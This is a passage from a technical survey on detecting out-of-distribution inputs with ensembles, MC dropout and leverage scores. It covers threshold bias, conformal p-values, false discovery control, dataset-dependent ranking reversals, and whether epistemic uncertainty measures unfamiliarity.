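For ensembles, the gap can be even larger. In the noise-free linear models that Young analysed, disagreement depends only on the part of an input outside the span of the training inputs. That part is zero for every training input, so every percentile of the training scores is also zero, and the detector would flag any new input that extends even slightly outside the span. Ensembles of ordinary networks don't reach this extreme, because the networks rarely fit noisy outcomes exactly, but they also agree most closely on the examples they all trained on. In a bagged ensemble, the engineer can score each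 training row using only the networks that didn't train on it. Only about 37% of the networks qualify, or three or four in an ensemble of ten, so the scores are noisy.

MC dropout has no comparable formula. Training lowers the dropout variance on the training inputs. The variance is higher on new inputs, by an amount that depends on how closely the network has fit individual training examples.

These differences can distort a ranking. If two methods both use the 95th percentile of their training scores, the one with the larger gap gets a threshold that is too low for fresh inputs, so it flags more inputs of every kind and looks like the better detector. Tsymbalov and colleagues took their thresholds from training rows, as did *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (2021), which tuned the disagreement threshold of a five-network ensemble on its training set.

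*On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles* (2021) recommends setting the threshold on validation data instead. In its test on an aluminium surface, the ensemble badly underestimated its errors in the forces on atoms. A disagreement threshold of 10 meV/Å let through errors of about 100 meV/Å. Lower thresholds can limit the errors, but they also cause many false alarms.

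### How many held-out inputs a strict threshold needs

Held-out scores remove the bias, but a high percentile needs a lot of them. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, convert a new input's score into a p-value by comparing it with n held-out scores:

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).

If the new input comes from the same distribution as the held-out inputs, the chance that p is 0.05 or less is at most 5%. Flagging inputs with p ≤ 0.05 therefore keeps the average false-alarm rate at or below 5%, whichever uncertainty score is used.

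The first section's table of ten buildings has five held-out scores. One of them is higher than building G's, so G has a p-value of 2/6. Buildings I and J scored higher than all five, so each has a p-value of 1/6, the lowest possible with five held-out scores.

With 31 held-out rows, the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or 3.1%, so a detector with a guaranteed false-alarm rate of 1% could never flag anything. Setting the threshold at the highest held-out score gives an average false-alarm rate of 3.1%, even if the software labels it the 99th percentile. A 1% rate requires at least 99 held-out rows. In the energy experiment described earlier, the validation set is a tenth of the 704 familiar buildings, or 70, which is too few.

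The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of held-out rows that the engineer might have drawn. If the threshold is the highest of 31 scores, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% whenever none of the 31 rows scores in the top 5% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.95³¹, or about 20%. With 70 rows and a target of 5%, the threshold is the third-highest score, and the true rate averages 4.2% with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points.

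Duchi's *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* shows that a threshold set from n held-out scores typically misses its target rate α by about √(α(1 − α)/n), and that no method could do much better. Keeping the typical error to half a percentage point at a 5% target therefore takes about 1,900 held-out rows. Low targets remain hard to hit in relative terms. Bates and colleagues point out that with 1,600 rows, the actual rate could easily exceed 1.5% when the target is 1%.

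This uncertainty can produce a false reversal in a small study. Each score has its own threshold, so two scores with the same nominal false-alarm rate of 5% may have true rates of 2% and 7%. Detector A above detects 29% of out-of-distribution inputs at a false-alarm rate of 2% and 51% at 7%, while detector B detects 51% and 53%. A could therefore appear far behind B or level with it, depending on which rows the researchers held out.

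Bates and colleagues also give stricter p-values that hold for a particular held-out set with a chosen level of confidence. With 1,000 held-out rows and 90% confidence, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) apply the same idea to benchmarks in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*. They argue that published AUROCs can overstate a detector's performance because test sets are finite, and they propose a corrected AUROC that is very unlikely to do so.

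### Fixed rules for leverage

Statisticians often flag high-leverage inputs without computing a percentile. *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles* describes two such rules, neither of which needs held-out data. One flags an input if its leverage exceeds the largest training leverage, and the other if its leverage exceeds a fixed multiple, usually two or three, of the average training leverage.

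The false-alarm rate of the second rule depends heavily on the number of features. The rates below are for a model with an intercept, normally distributed features, and far more training rows than features.

| Features | False alarms at twice the average | False alarms at three times the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.2% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | Almost none | Almost none |

With many features, the leverages of familiar inputs cluster closely around their average, so hardly any reach twice that value. A threshold of twice the average leverage is therefore at about the 92nd percentile for a model with two features and the 97th for one with eight. With 100 features, it could miss OOD inputs that a 95th-percentile threshold would catch. A study that uses this threshold for leverage and the 95th percentile for an ensemble compares the two at different false-alarm rates.

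The largest training leverage makes geometric sense as a threshold because any input with higher leverage lies outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training point. But a single row sets this threshold, so one typing error in the training table could raise it so far that the detector flags almost nothing. The detector also never flags an input inside the hull, so it misses holes in the training data unless the engineer computes leverage on nonlinear features.

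### When OOD inputs are rare

When OOD inputs are rare, most flags can be wrong even at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector flags half of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, or 495, so only 50 of its 545 flags, about 9%, are correct.

High thresholds are therefore better when OOD inputs are rare, and B outperforms A at high thresholds. At the 99th percentile, both detectors would raise 99 false alarms in this example. B would catch 50 OOD inputs and A would catch 20, so 34% of B's flags would be correct, compared with 17% of A's. A would be the worse detector for this job, even though it has the higher AUROC.

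When inputs arrive in batches, the engineer can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong, instead of choosing a percentile.

1. Compute a p-value for each of the m inputs and sort them from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most αk/m, where α is the limit on the false discovery rate.
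3. Flag the k inputs with the lowest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

Bates and colleagues proved that this works with conformal p-values, on average over held-out sets. The threshold now depends on the whole batch and becomes stricter when OOD inputs are rare.

Hennhöfer and Preisach applied the procedure to simulated batches of 1,000 inputs, 50 of them OOD, with 1,000 held-out scores and a limit of 10%. Two scores had an AUROC of 0.9, but one detected 49.5% of the OOD inputs on average and the other detected 0.02%. A third score, with an AUROC of 0.8, detected 9.6%, more than the second score with an AUROC of 0.9.

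With too few held-out rows, the procedure can miss most OOD inputs even when the score is perfect. With 1,000 held-out rows, the lowest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so in a batch of 1,000 the procedure flags either no inputs or at least ten. With a perfect score, it detects all the OOD inputs if the batch contains ten, but if the batch contains five, it usually flags nothing and detects only 3.1% of them on average.

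Results can also vary greatly from one held-out set to another. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.99 and 20 OOD inputs per batch, the detection rate averaged 43%, but it was below about 10% for a tenth of the held-out sets and above about 70% for another tenth.

Engineers may also choose the cutoff after seeing which inputs it flags, but the ordinary guarantee doesn't cover that case. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the share of flags that are wrong. These bounds hold for all cutoffs at once, so they remain valid after such a choice.

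### Different cutoffs for different methods

Some published comparisons use a different cutoff for each method. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks through Statistical Inference on Latent Space*, trained classifiers on handwritten digits with one digit left out, then tested whether each method rejected images of the missing digit. Their method, which is related to leverage, fits a Gaussian to each hidden layer's activations for each class and converts an image's probability under these Gaussians into a confidence between 0 and 1.

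The comparison used a confidence threshold of 0.5 for rejecting images under the leverage-score method, but 0.99 under MC dropout and ensembles, because those two tend to be overconfident. The leverage-score method also has two percentiles to set, and the comparison covered three pairs. These results are for networks with two hidden layers.

| Method | Drop rate in training | Correct predictions rejected | Missing digit rejected |
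|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-space, loosest setting | 0.5 | 6.7% | 75.6% |
| Latent-space, middle setting | 0.5 | 12.3% | 87.9% |
| Latent-space, strictest setting | 0.5 | 24.7% | 97.3% |
| MC dropout | 0.5 | 9.8% | 67.4% |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.5 | 3.1% | 43.1% |
| MC dropout | 0.2 | 2.0% | 26.7% |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.2 | 4.8% | 51.7% |

Whether MC dropout or the ensemble ranks higher depends on the drop rate. At 0.5, MC dropout rejected more images of the missing digit, and at 0.2 the ensemble did. In both cases, the method that rejected more of these images also rejected more correct predictions. The table can't show which is the better detector because their false-alarm rates always differ.

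The latent-space method's lead over MC dropout is more convincing than its lead over the ensemble. At its loosest setting, it rejected fewer correct predictions and more images of the missing digit than MC dropout with a drop rate of 0.5, though results varied by 12 to 16 percentage points depending on which digit was missing. The lead over the ensemble is harder to judge because none of the latent-space method's settings rejected as few correct predictions as the ensemble did.

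A cutoff above 0.99 would not make the ensemble reject more images. Its confidence is the share of its ten networks that vote for the most popular digit, so a cutoff of 0.99 already rejects every image on which they don't all agree. Ensembles for regression don't have this limit, because the standard deviation of their predictions can take any non-negative value.

When Raonić and colleagues compared their score with MC dropout on the wave problem, they set every method's cutoff 1.5 standard deviations from its mean score. This rule doesn't fix the false-alarm rate, which depends on the shape of the score distribution. The rate would be 6.7% for scores that follow a bell curve and 8.2% for scores that follow an exponential curve, which has a longer upper tail.

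That difference is too small to explain MC dropout's poor result. MC dropout sorted 68% of the waves correctly with two passes and 41% with 32, compared with 87% for the diffusion score. The order is the same by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff. The diffusion score had an AUROC of 0.96, while MC dropout had 0.64 with two passes and 0.53 with 32.

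## Why does the ranking change from one dataset to another?

In *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, leverage had the highest coverage of 11 scores on the California housing dataset and the third-lowest on the energy dataset. Some of this variation is probably chance, but some comes from differences between the datasets. No study appears to have changed one property of a dataset at a time and compared ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and leverage, so several of the explanations rest on formulas or small tests.

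No score can be best on every dataset, because the best possible score depends on both the familiar inputs and the OOD inputs. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, write it as the likelihood ratio

p_ood(x) / p_id(x),

which is how common an input is among OOD inputs divided by how common it is among familiar ones. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this ratio gives the highest possible detection rate at every false-alarm rate. If the OOD inputs are random points spread evenly over a box, p_ood is constant, so the best score is highest where training data are rarest. If they are white wines, the best score is highest where white wines are common and red ones are rare. Ensembles, MC dropout and leverage use no information about the OOD inputs, so how close each comes to the ideal varies with the dataset.

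### One cloud, several clusters or a grid

Leverage suits data that form a single cluster. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the density of the training data falls steadily as leverage rises. If the OOD points are also evenly spread, leverage ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio, so no other score can detect OOD points better.

When the training data form several clusters, leverage can be low in the gaps between them. MC dropout and ensembles can fail there too. Pequignot and colleagues trained networks on 120 points in two patches along a line. MC dropout failed to flag the unfamiliar regions, and an ensemble of ten networks did poorly, especially between the patches. In a classification test with two crescent-shaped clusters, de Mathelin and colleagues found both methods overconfident away from the data. Neither showed any uncertainty in two areas that contained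 no training examples.

In a designed grid, leverage may be unable to rank the in-distribution rows. For example, if four features are each either −1 or 1 and the table contains all 16 combinations, every row has a leverage of 5/16. The centre of the grid, which contains no data, has the lowest leverage of all, 1/16.

The energy table combines each of its 12 building shapes with the same set of orientations and glazing options. Orientation is stored as a whole number from 2 to 5, and each value is equally common. The two end values add 1.8 to a building's squared Mahalanobis distance and the two middle values add 0.2, whether or not orientation affects the heating load. This could help explain why leverage ranked errors so badly on that table. Recomputing leverage without the orientation column would test this directly.

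### Columns that repeat each other

When features are strongly correlated, leverage is very sensitive to small inconsistencies between them. Suppose two standardised features have correlation r, and a new input has 0.1 for one and −0.1 for the other. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 0.02/(1 − r), which is 0.2 when r is 0.9 and 20 when r is 0.999. The average for familiar inputs is 2. If the new data come from a source that rounds its measurements differently, leverage could flag almost all of them, even though the rounding hardly affects the predictions.

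The energy table is an extreme case because its surface-area column always equals the wall area plus twice the roof area, since each building's floor has the same area as its roof. XᵀX therefore has no inverse, and the ordinary leverage formula doesn't work. An engineer can drop one of the three columns or add the ridge constant λ. A building that breaks the area rule by 0.1, measured along the direction in which the table's data don't vary, gains 0.01 of leverage if λ is 1 but 10 if λ is 0.001. Grasselli and colleagues found that λ made little difference in atomistic models, but here the choice of λ would determine whether such a building gets an ordinary score or an enormous one. Khurshid and colleagues used correlations to select features, which may have removed the problem before they computed leverage.

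These effects follow from the formula, but their influence on published rankings is unknown.

### Rows and features

The average training leverage equals the number of features divided by the number of training rows. In the comparison by Khurshid and colleagues, it would be about 0.0006 for California housing (eight features, 14,448 rows) and 0.04 for Boston housing (13 features, 354 rows). This difference in scale doesn't affect a percentile threshold.

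The ratio of rows to features matters because leverage relies on estimates of how much the data vary in each direction, and these are poor when there are few rows per feature. Suppose the features are independent, each with a true variance of 1. With 500 rows and eight features, the estimated variances range from about 0.76 to 1.27 depending on the direction. With 100 features, they range from about 0.31 to 2.09, so the same deviation can have nearly seven times as much leverage in one direction as in another, purely by chance. Last-layer leverage would have this problem with a wide network and a small table, though λ reduces it.

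How much an ensemble's networks disagree also depends on the ratio of weights to training rows. Pequignot and colleagues used one hidden layer, with 50 units for small datasets and 100 for large ones. Their network had 401 weights for about 277 training rows on the yacht dataset, and 1,101 weights for about 41,000 rows on the protein dataset. Many more combinations of weights fit the yacht data, so networks trained on it can disagree more. Whether the extra disagreement helps detection depends on how much of it occurs on familiar inputs.

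### Noise and bends in the outcome

Leverage on the raw features doesn't depend on the outcomes, but ensemble disagreement can grow with their noise. In a bagged ensemble, disagreement is roughly σ√h, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise near the input and h is the input's leverage. A familiar building with a leverage of 0.2 in a noisy region, where σ is 3, would get a disagreement of 1.34. An unfamiliar building with a leverage of 1.5 in a quiet region, where σ is 1, would get 1.22. The ensemble would therefore rank the unfamiliar building below the familiar one, even though its leverage is higher. In a table with uneven noise, leverage should therefore be better for detecting new kinds of input, and the ensemble for detecting large errors.

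How noise is handled during training can also change how much an ensemble's members disagree. *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting* (2026) varied β, a setting that controls how the loss weights examples, in a test on synthetic data with 500 training points. Raising β from 0.5 to 1 roughly doubled the ensemble's average epistemic uncertainty, from 0.048 to 0.096, but left its forecast score almost unchanged (0.9065 and 0.9060). An engineer therefore could not use the forecast score to choose between the two settings, even though their warning scores differ. The doubling is uncertain, since the higher figure varied by 0.088 across the five datasets.

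*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) argues that ordinary training can't separate epistemic uncertainty from noise, because each input comes with only one outcome. It proposes training on pairs of independent outcomes for the same input. The noise in the two outcomes is unrelated, so any correlation between the model's predictions for them must come from epistemic uncertainty. In a synthetic test, tripling the noise did not affect the measured epistemic uncertainty. Most tabular regression datasets record only one outcome per input, so they can't be used for this kind of training.

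The comparison also depends on how sharply the true function bends. De Mathelin and colleagues note that if a function can change by at most k per unit of distance, the maximum difference between two functions that fit the data is proportional to the distance from the training inputs. For a building 3 units from the nearest training example, two functions that fit that example exactly can differ by at most 2 × 3 × k, which is 12 if k is 2 but only 0.6 if k is 0.1. If the function changes gently, the prediction for a distant input may therefore be almost certain. Leverage would still flag that input, but an ensemble whose members had all learned the gentle slope would not. If the function bends sharply within the training range, the networks in an ensemble may disagree about familiar inputs near the bend, which raises the threshold and makes the ensemble miss some unfamiliar inputs. Both effects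 are plausible but untested as causes of the published reversals.

Verdoja and Kyrki found that the variance from MC dropout can grow with the size of the prediction, so the size of the outcome may matter more than its shape for this method. If an engineer standardises the outcomes first, the relevant size is the distance from the average outcome. MC dropout might then do well on a table where the withheld rows have extreme outcomes, and badly on one where their outcomes are average.

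### Why random points are easier to detect in wide tables

Random points drawn from a box around the data are much easier to detect when the dataset has many features. A few extreme rows can stretch each feature's range well beyond most of the data. If nearly all the data lie in the middle half of each range, a random point falls in that region with probability 0.5^d, where d is the number of features.

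The next table applies this to seven of the tables that Pequignot and colleagues used. They drew 1,000 random points for each.

| Table | Rows | Features | Chance of landing among the data | Expected number out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 9,568 | 4 | 6.25% | 63 |
| Yacht resistance | 308 | 6 | 1.56% | 16 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 8 | 0.39% | 4 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 9 | 0.20% | 2 |
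| Red wine | 1,599 | 11 | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| Boston housing | 506 | 13 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Naval propulsion | 11,034 | 16 | 0.002% | 0.02 |

A detector can't distinguish random points that land among the data from familiar rows. If it detects all the others perfectly, its AUROC is 1 minus half the share of random points that land among the data, or 0.97 for the power plant and almost exactly 1 for Boston housing. The gap between the datasets is larger if the data fill more of each feature's range. When they fill 80%, a random point lands among the data 41% of the time with four features and 5.5% of the time with 13, so the highest possible AUROCs are 0.80 and 0.97.

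Leverage gets close to these limits even when the features are independent. If the data are spread evenly over the middle half of each feature's range, leverage has an AUROC of 0.96 with four features and above 0.999 with 13. Correlations between features make the test even easier. In the energy table, for example, a random point almost never satisfies the surface-area rule.

Pequignot and colleagues nevertheless report that MC dropout's uncertainty did not distinguish random points from real rows in this test, while an ensemble of five networks partly distinguished them. Their networks had only one hidden layer and a dropout rate of 0.05. In such a network, an unfamiliar combination of input values may not activate any unit unusually strongly.

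### Training choices that interact with the dataset

Wider networks tend to disagree less with one another. Kirsch (2024) suggests in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that a wide network averages over many parts of itself, much as an ensemble averages over its members. When Kirsch trained networks of different widths on handwritten digits, the wider ones disagreed less, but their AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing improved slightly.

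Ensemble members can disagree less without making detection worse. For example, if each member is the average of 64 networks, the variance between members is a 64th of the variance between single networks. In regression this is true for every input, so ordering the inputs by variance gives the same result. Using wider networks changes that order only if disagreement shrinks by a larger factor on some inputs than on others. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) gives one reason to expect this to vary between datasets. In its analysis, the variance of an ensemble of very flexible models matches a Bayesian uncertainty only under strong independence assumptions, which realistic features don't satisfy.

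Wider networks also have less dropout variance, which again matters only if the variance shrinks more for some inputs than for others. *Stochastic Neural Networks with Infinite Width are Deterministic* (2022) reports that the variance fell roughly as width to the power −0.7, so a layer ten times as wide would have about a fifth of the variance. The variance was similar on test and training points.

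Engineers usually choose the drop rate and weight decay to make a single network accurate. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, point out that this may not suit an ensemble. For squared error,

ensemble error = average error of the members − variance of their predictions.

If the true heating load is 11, the five earlier predictions of 7, 9, 12, 14 and 8 have an average squared error of 7.8 and a variance of 6.8. The ensemble predicts their mean, so its squared error is the difference between these two numbers, 1. Tuning each network separately reduces the average squared error without accounting for the variance, which is also the warning score.

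Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared tuning each network in an ensemble separately with tuning the whole ensemble jointly, on image, graph, tabular and text classification. Joint tuning generally did as well as separate tuning or better, but the size of the effect varied considerably between tasks. It clearly helped with early stopping, which ends training when validation error stops falling. Jointly tuning weight decay had less consistent effects.

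Early stopping can affect ensembles differently on different datasets because networks learn some directions in the data much more slowly than others. In a linear model, each training step multiplies the remaining influence of a random starting weight by 1 − ηs, where η is the step size and s measures how much the feature varies in the training data. For a feature with ηs = 0.01, almost nothing remains after 1,000 steps. For a second feature with ηs = 0.0001, 90% remains after 1,000 steps and almost nothing after 100,000. Networks with different starting weights would therefore still disagree about inputs with unusual values of the second feature if early stopping ended training after 1,000 steps, but not if the dataset needed 100,000.

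### How much of the variation is chance?

Five tables are too few to establish that one score is generally better than another. In the comparison by Khurshid and colleagues, the ensemble had higher coverage than leverage on four of the five. If each score were equally likely to win on any table, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur 37.5% of the time. Even a 5–0 split would not be significant at the usual 5% level. Neural activation coverage was best on six of the ten tables that Franke and colleagues used. If three methods were equally likely to win on each table, a given method would win at least six of the ten about 8% of the time.

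*Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* examined this problem on a much larger scale. It did not test OOD detection, but it shows how much evidence a reliable ranking needs. Its 22 datasets range from 475 to 13,094 compounds, each described by 2,248 features. The network predicts a yes-or-no property in 13 datasets and a number in the other nine.

The researchers compared LightGBM, five kinds of single network and an ensemble version of each. They divided each dataset into five parts, keeping similar molecules together, and used each part in turn as the test set. They did this for ten divisions, with five sets of starting weights for each, which gave 250 scores per method on each dataset. The full study required 1,826,000 model fits.

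The table gives the average ranks of seven of the 11 methods, where 1 is best. The Brier score measures the quality of the probabilities in yes-or-no tasks, and the interval score measures the quality of the error margins in regression. An asterisk marks a method that was significantly worse than the leading method, the ensemble with MC dropout.

| Method | Main prediction measure, 22 datasets | Brier score, 13 datasets | Interval score, 9 datasets |
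|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with MC dropout | 2.73 | 3.54 | 2.67 |
| Ensemble with last-layer Laplace | 3.20 | 5.46 | 3.44 |
| Deep ensemble | 4.20 | 4.54 | 6.00 |
| LightGBM | 6.36* | 4.23 | 3.56 |
| MC dropout | 7.91* | 7.69 | 5.67 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 8.16* | 9.23* | 9.22* |
| Single network | 8.70* | 8.38* | 10.33* |

On the interval score, MC dropout ranked three places behind the leader on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 11 methods, the standard error of the difference between two average ranks is 1.0 for 22 datasets and 1.6 for nine. The threshold for significance also has to be stricter because comparing 55 pairs of methods creates many chances for a false positive. A difference must therefore be roughly three places to be significant on 22 datasets, and roughly five on nine. A comparison on five datasets could detect only even larger differences.

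Last-layer Laplace, whose uncertainty is a form of last-layer leverage, did badly on its own, perhaps partly because it was calibrated differently. The researchers multiplied its total uncertainty by a constant, but for MC dropout and deep ensembles they added a constant amount of noise to the variance.

Smaller versions of the study often had a different top-ranked method. With one test set and one set of starting weights, the top-ranked method was the same as in the full study in 37% of cases on the main measure, 20% on the Brier score and 39% on the interval score. For the same number of test scores, using all five parts of a dataset reproduced the full ranking better than using one part with five sets of starting weights, so the choice of test rows seems to matter more than chance in training. Paplhám and colleagues also found that rankings were stable across training runs when they compared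 14 uncertainty methods on image classification.

Tuning on a single validation split was also unreliable. The search for the neural network covered 32 combinations of settings, including dropout rates from 0.10 to 0.75, widths from 128 to 1,024 units and a wide range of weight decay values. Tuning on one split gave the same combination as tuning on all five in only 18% of cases for the network and 19% for LightGBM. With four splits, agreement rose to 59% and 67%.

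Settings chosen by tuning on one split also performed worse across all five splits. For the network, the typical drop in performance was 1.28 times the gap between the best combination and the median one, so tuning on one split did no better than picking the median combination. The stored results don't show how much this would affect the final test scores, but the dropout rate and weight decay directly affect MC dropout and ensemble scores. If methods are tuned on only one split, their ranking may therefore partly reflect luck in tuning.

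### What average ranks hide

LightGBM's average rank on the main measure was 6.36, close to the 6 expected from random ranks. But it ranked first on more datasets than any other method, and last on at least one. A method that came sixth every time would have nearly the same average but would be a very different choice for an engineer. Leverage shows a similar pattern in the comparison by Khurshid and colleagues, where it ranked first, fifth, ninth, third and eighth by coverage on the five tables, an average of 5.2.

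A method's average rank also depends on which other methods are compared. Five of the 11 methods in the drug study were ensembles of similar networks. If all five were slightly better than LightGBM on a dataset, LightGBM would rank five places lower than it would without them, even if the differences were too small to matter.

To check whether the reversals were real, the researchers tested each dataset separately, using the ten divisions as repeated measurements. They found differences between methods in all 44 combinations of dataset and measure. On many datasets, the test ruled out every method except LightGBM as the best, while on many others it ruled out LightGBM. Chance differences between the divisions therefore don't explain all of LightGBM's changes in rank. However, the ten divisions reuse the same compounds, so the test doesn't show whether LightGBM would again be the best method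 on new compounds measured for the same property.

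## Is high uncertainty the same thing as unfamiliarity?

A model can be certain, sometimes justifiably, about an input unlike anything in its training data, so ensembles, MC dropout and leverage scores can miss unfamiliar inputs even when they estimate uncertainty well. One criticism of using them as detectors is that uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. Another is that a model's uncertainty away from its training data depends largely on its built-in assumptions.

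### Uncertainty shrinks with more data

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues consider a Bayesian model with unlimited training data from the familiar distribution. The data eventually determine the model's weights, so its epistemic uncertainty vanishes for every input, including unfamiliar ones. Epistemic uncertainty therefore can't be a measure of unfamiliarity.

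The earlier straight-line model, trained at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, shows the effect. If n training rows are spread equally over these inputs, the leverage at x is (1 + x²/2)/n. The standard deviation of the prediction is σ times the square root of the leverage, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

| Training rows | Uncertainty at x = 6 | Leverage at x = 6 | Leverage at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
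| 5 | 1.95σ | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 0.19σ | 0.038 | 0.006 |
| 50,000 | 0.019σ | 0.00038 | 0.00006 |

The model's uncertainty at x = 6 is 100 times smaller with 50,000 rows than with five, though none of the new rows is closer to 6. This low uncertainty is justified only because the relationship is a straight line. If the relationship followed y = x up to x = 3 and then levelled off, the correct value at x = 6 would be 3, but the model would predict about 6 with the same tiny uncertainty.

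The leverage at x = 6 shrinks as the training set grows, but it is always 6.3 times as high as the leverage at x = 2, which is the 95th percentile for familiar inputs. A detector with a percentile threshold would therefore flag x = 6 in every row of the table, whereas a fixed cutoff of 1 would flag it with five training rows but not with 500.

Ridge leverage can distinguish rare directions from common ones more strongly as the training set grows. Suppose λ is 1, and the average squared feature value is 1 along a common direction and 0.001 along a rare one. With 100 training rows, a component along the rare direction adds 92 times as much leverage as one of the same size along the common direction. With 10,000 rows, it adds 909 times as much. Along a direction absent from the data, ridge leverage doesn't shrink at all, because the divisor is always λ. For last-layer leverage, this assumes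 that the activations stay the same, but a network retrained on more data may learn different ones.

To test their argument, Li and colleagues took features from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and trained a new last layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. They estimated the uncertainty about that layer's weights with a Laplace approximation. As the training set grew, OOD detection got worse and approached the performance of a network with a single fixed set of weights.

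The experiment scored inputs by their highest class probability, not by epistemic variance. Uncertainty about the weights lowers that probability, but the effect fades as the variance shrinks. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ranking inputs by epistemic variance alone would have become less effective.

The total variance in regression has the same weakness. In the straight-line example with 500 rows, it is 1.038σ² at the unfamiliar input x = 6 and 1.006σ² at the familiar input x = 2. If the noise variance at x = 2 were 5% higher, the familiar input would get the higher score. With only five rows, the totals are 4.8σ² and 1.6σ², so a small difference in noise would not change the ranking.

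### Do ensembles and MC dropout shrink too?

In practice, an ensemble's disagreement may not shrink as the argument predicts. In Young's linear models, the disagreement comes from directions missing from the training data, and more data of the same kind does not constrain them. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reports that, contrary to theory, the epistemic uncertainty of several leading methods did not fall steadily as training data increased. The paper leaves open whether this also happens in regression.

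Results on large datasets also count against the strongest form of the objection. With ImageNet as the familiar data, *probly* reports that deep ensembles clearly beat a single network at OOD detection. In Blørstad and colleagues' regression tests, ensemble disagreement rose far more under the shift on the large housing dataset than on the small diabetes one. The two datasets differ in other ways, but the large training set didn't stop disagreement from rising.

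These methods may still work better with small datasets. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) found that Bayesian scores beat the corresponding scores from single networks with at most 5,000 training images. That fits Li and colleagues' argument but doesn't show that the advantage disappears with more data.

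The objection mostly doesn't apply to MC dropout if the drop rate is fixed. In Verdoja and Kyrki's simplest network, the variance doesn't depend on the number of training examples, so it doesn't shrink as examples are added, but only because it doesn't measure how much the network has learned from the data.

### Uncertainty away from the data depends on the model

Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* that the usual training loss, negative log-likelihood, makes a network's uncertainty realistic only for inputs like the training examples. In one test, the training inputs x ran from −4 to 4, and each outcome was close to either x³ − 50 or x³ + 50, with equal probability. A flexible network learned both possibilities, but its uncertainty was lowest outside the training range.

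A Bayesian network that could predict only a single bell curve of fixed width failed differently. It learned the average, x³, and its epistemic uncertainty almost vanished within the training range. At x = 0 it predicted about 0, although every outcome there was close to −50 or 50. Low epistemic uncertainty showed only that the network had found the best prediction its design allowed.

For a Bayesian model, uncertainty away from the data depends on its prior over functions, which specifies how plausible each function is before training. Training rules out functions that fit the data badly, and the uncertainty at a new input is the spread among the predictions of those that remain. This prior over functions, which engineers rarely choose directly, follows from the network's design and the prior on its weights.

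In the earlier problem, outcomes follow sin(x) and the training inputs lie between −π and π. One model assumes the curve is a·sin(x) and learns only a. Another assumes b₁x + b₂x³ + b₃x⁵ and learns the three coefficients. With many evenly spread training inputs, both match the true curve to within about 0.02 in the training range, but their predictions differ greatly at x = 5, where the true value is −0.96.

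| Model | Prediction at x = 5 | Variance at x = 5, relative to x = 1.57 |
|---|---|---|
| a·sin(x) | −0.96 | 0.92 times |
| b₁x + b₂x³ + b₃x⁵ | 3.2 | About 12,000 times |

The input x = 5 is equally far from the training data for the sine model and the polynomial. The sine model's only unknown is the height of the wave, so its uncertainty is slightly lower at x = 5 than at x = 1.57, a familiar input. Its predictions are better than the polynomial's, but its uncertainty is useless for detecting that x = 5 is unfamiliar.

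*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) reports a conflict between predicting accurately and detecting unfamiliar inputs, using two Gaussian processes trained on periodic data. The first assumed only that nearby inputs have similar outcomes, and it became uncertain outside the training range. The second assumed a repeating pattern and stayed confident there. The second model's average squared error on test data was 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the first, though both figures varied widely between runs.

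They also explain why the first Gaussian process makes a good detector. Its variance at x is

k(x, x) − Σ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ),

where k measures the similarity between two inputs, the xᵢ are the training inputs, and the βᵢ are weights that depend on x and the training inputs. If similarity depends only on distance, the first term is constant and the second is large where training inputs are common. The variance is then roughly a constant minus the density of the training data. For a very wide network of ReLU units, the first term changes with x and k doesn't behave like a measure of distance, so the variance no longer follows the density.

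Better approximations to Bayesian inference don't solve this problem. D'Angelo and Henning used exact inference for very wide networks and a highly accurate sampling method for ordinary ones, and found similar patterns of uncertainty. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe had reached the same conclusion in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021).

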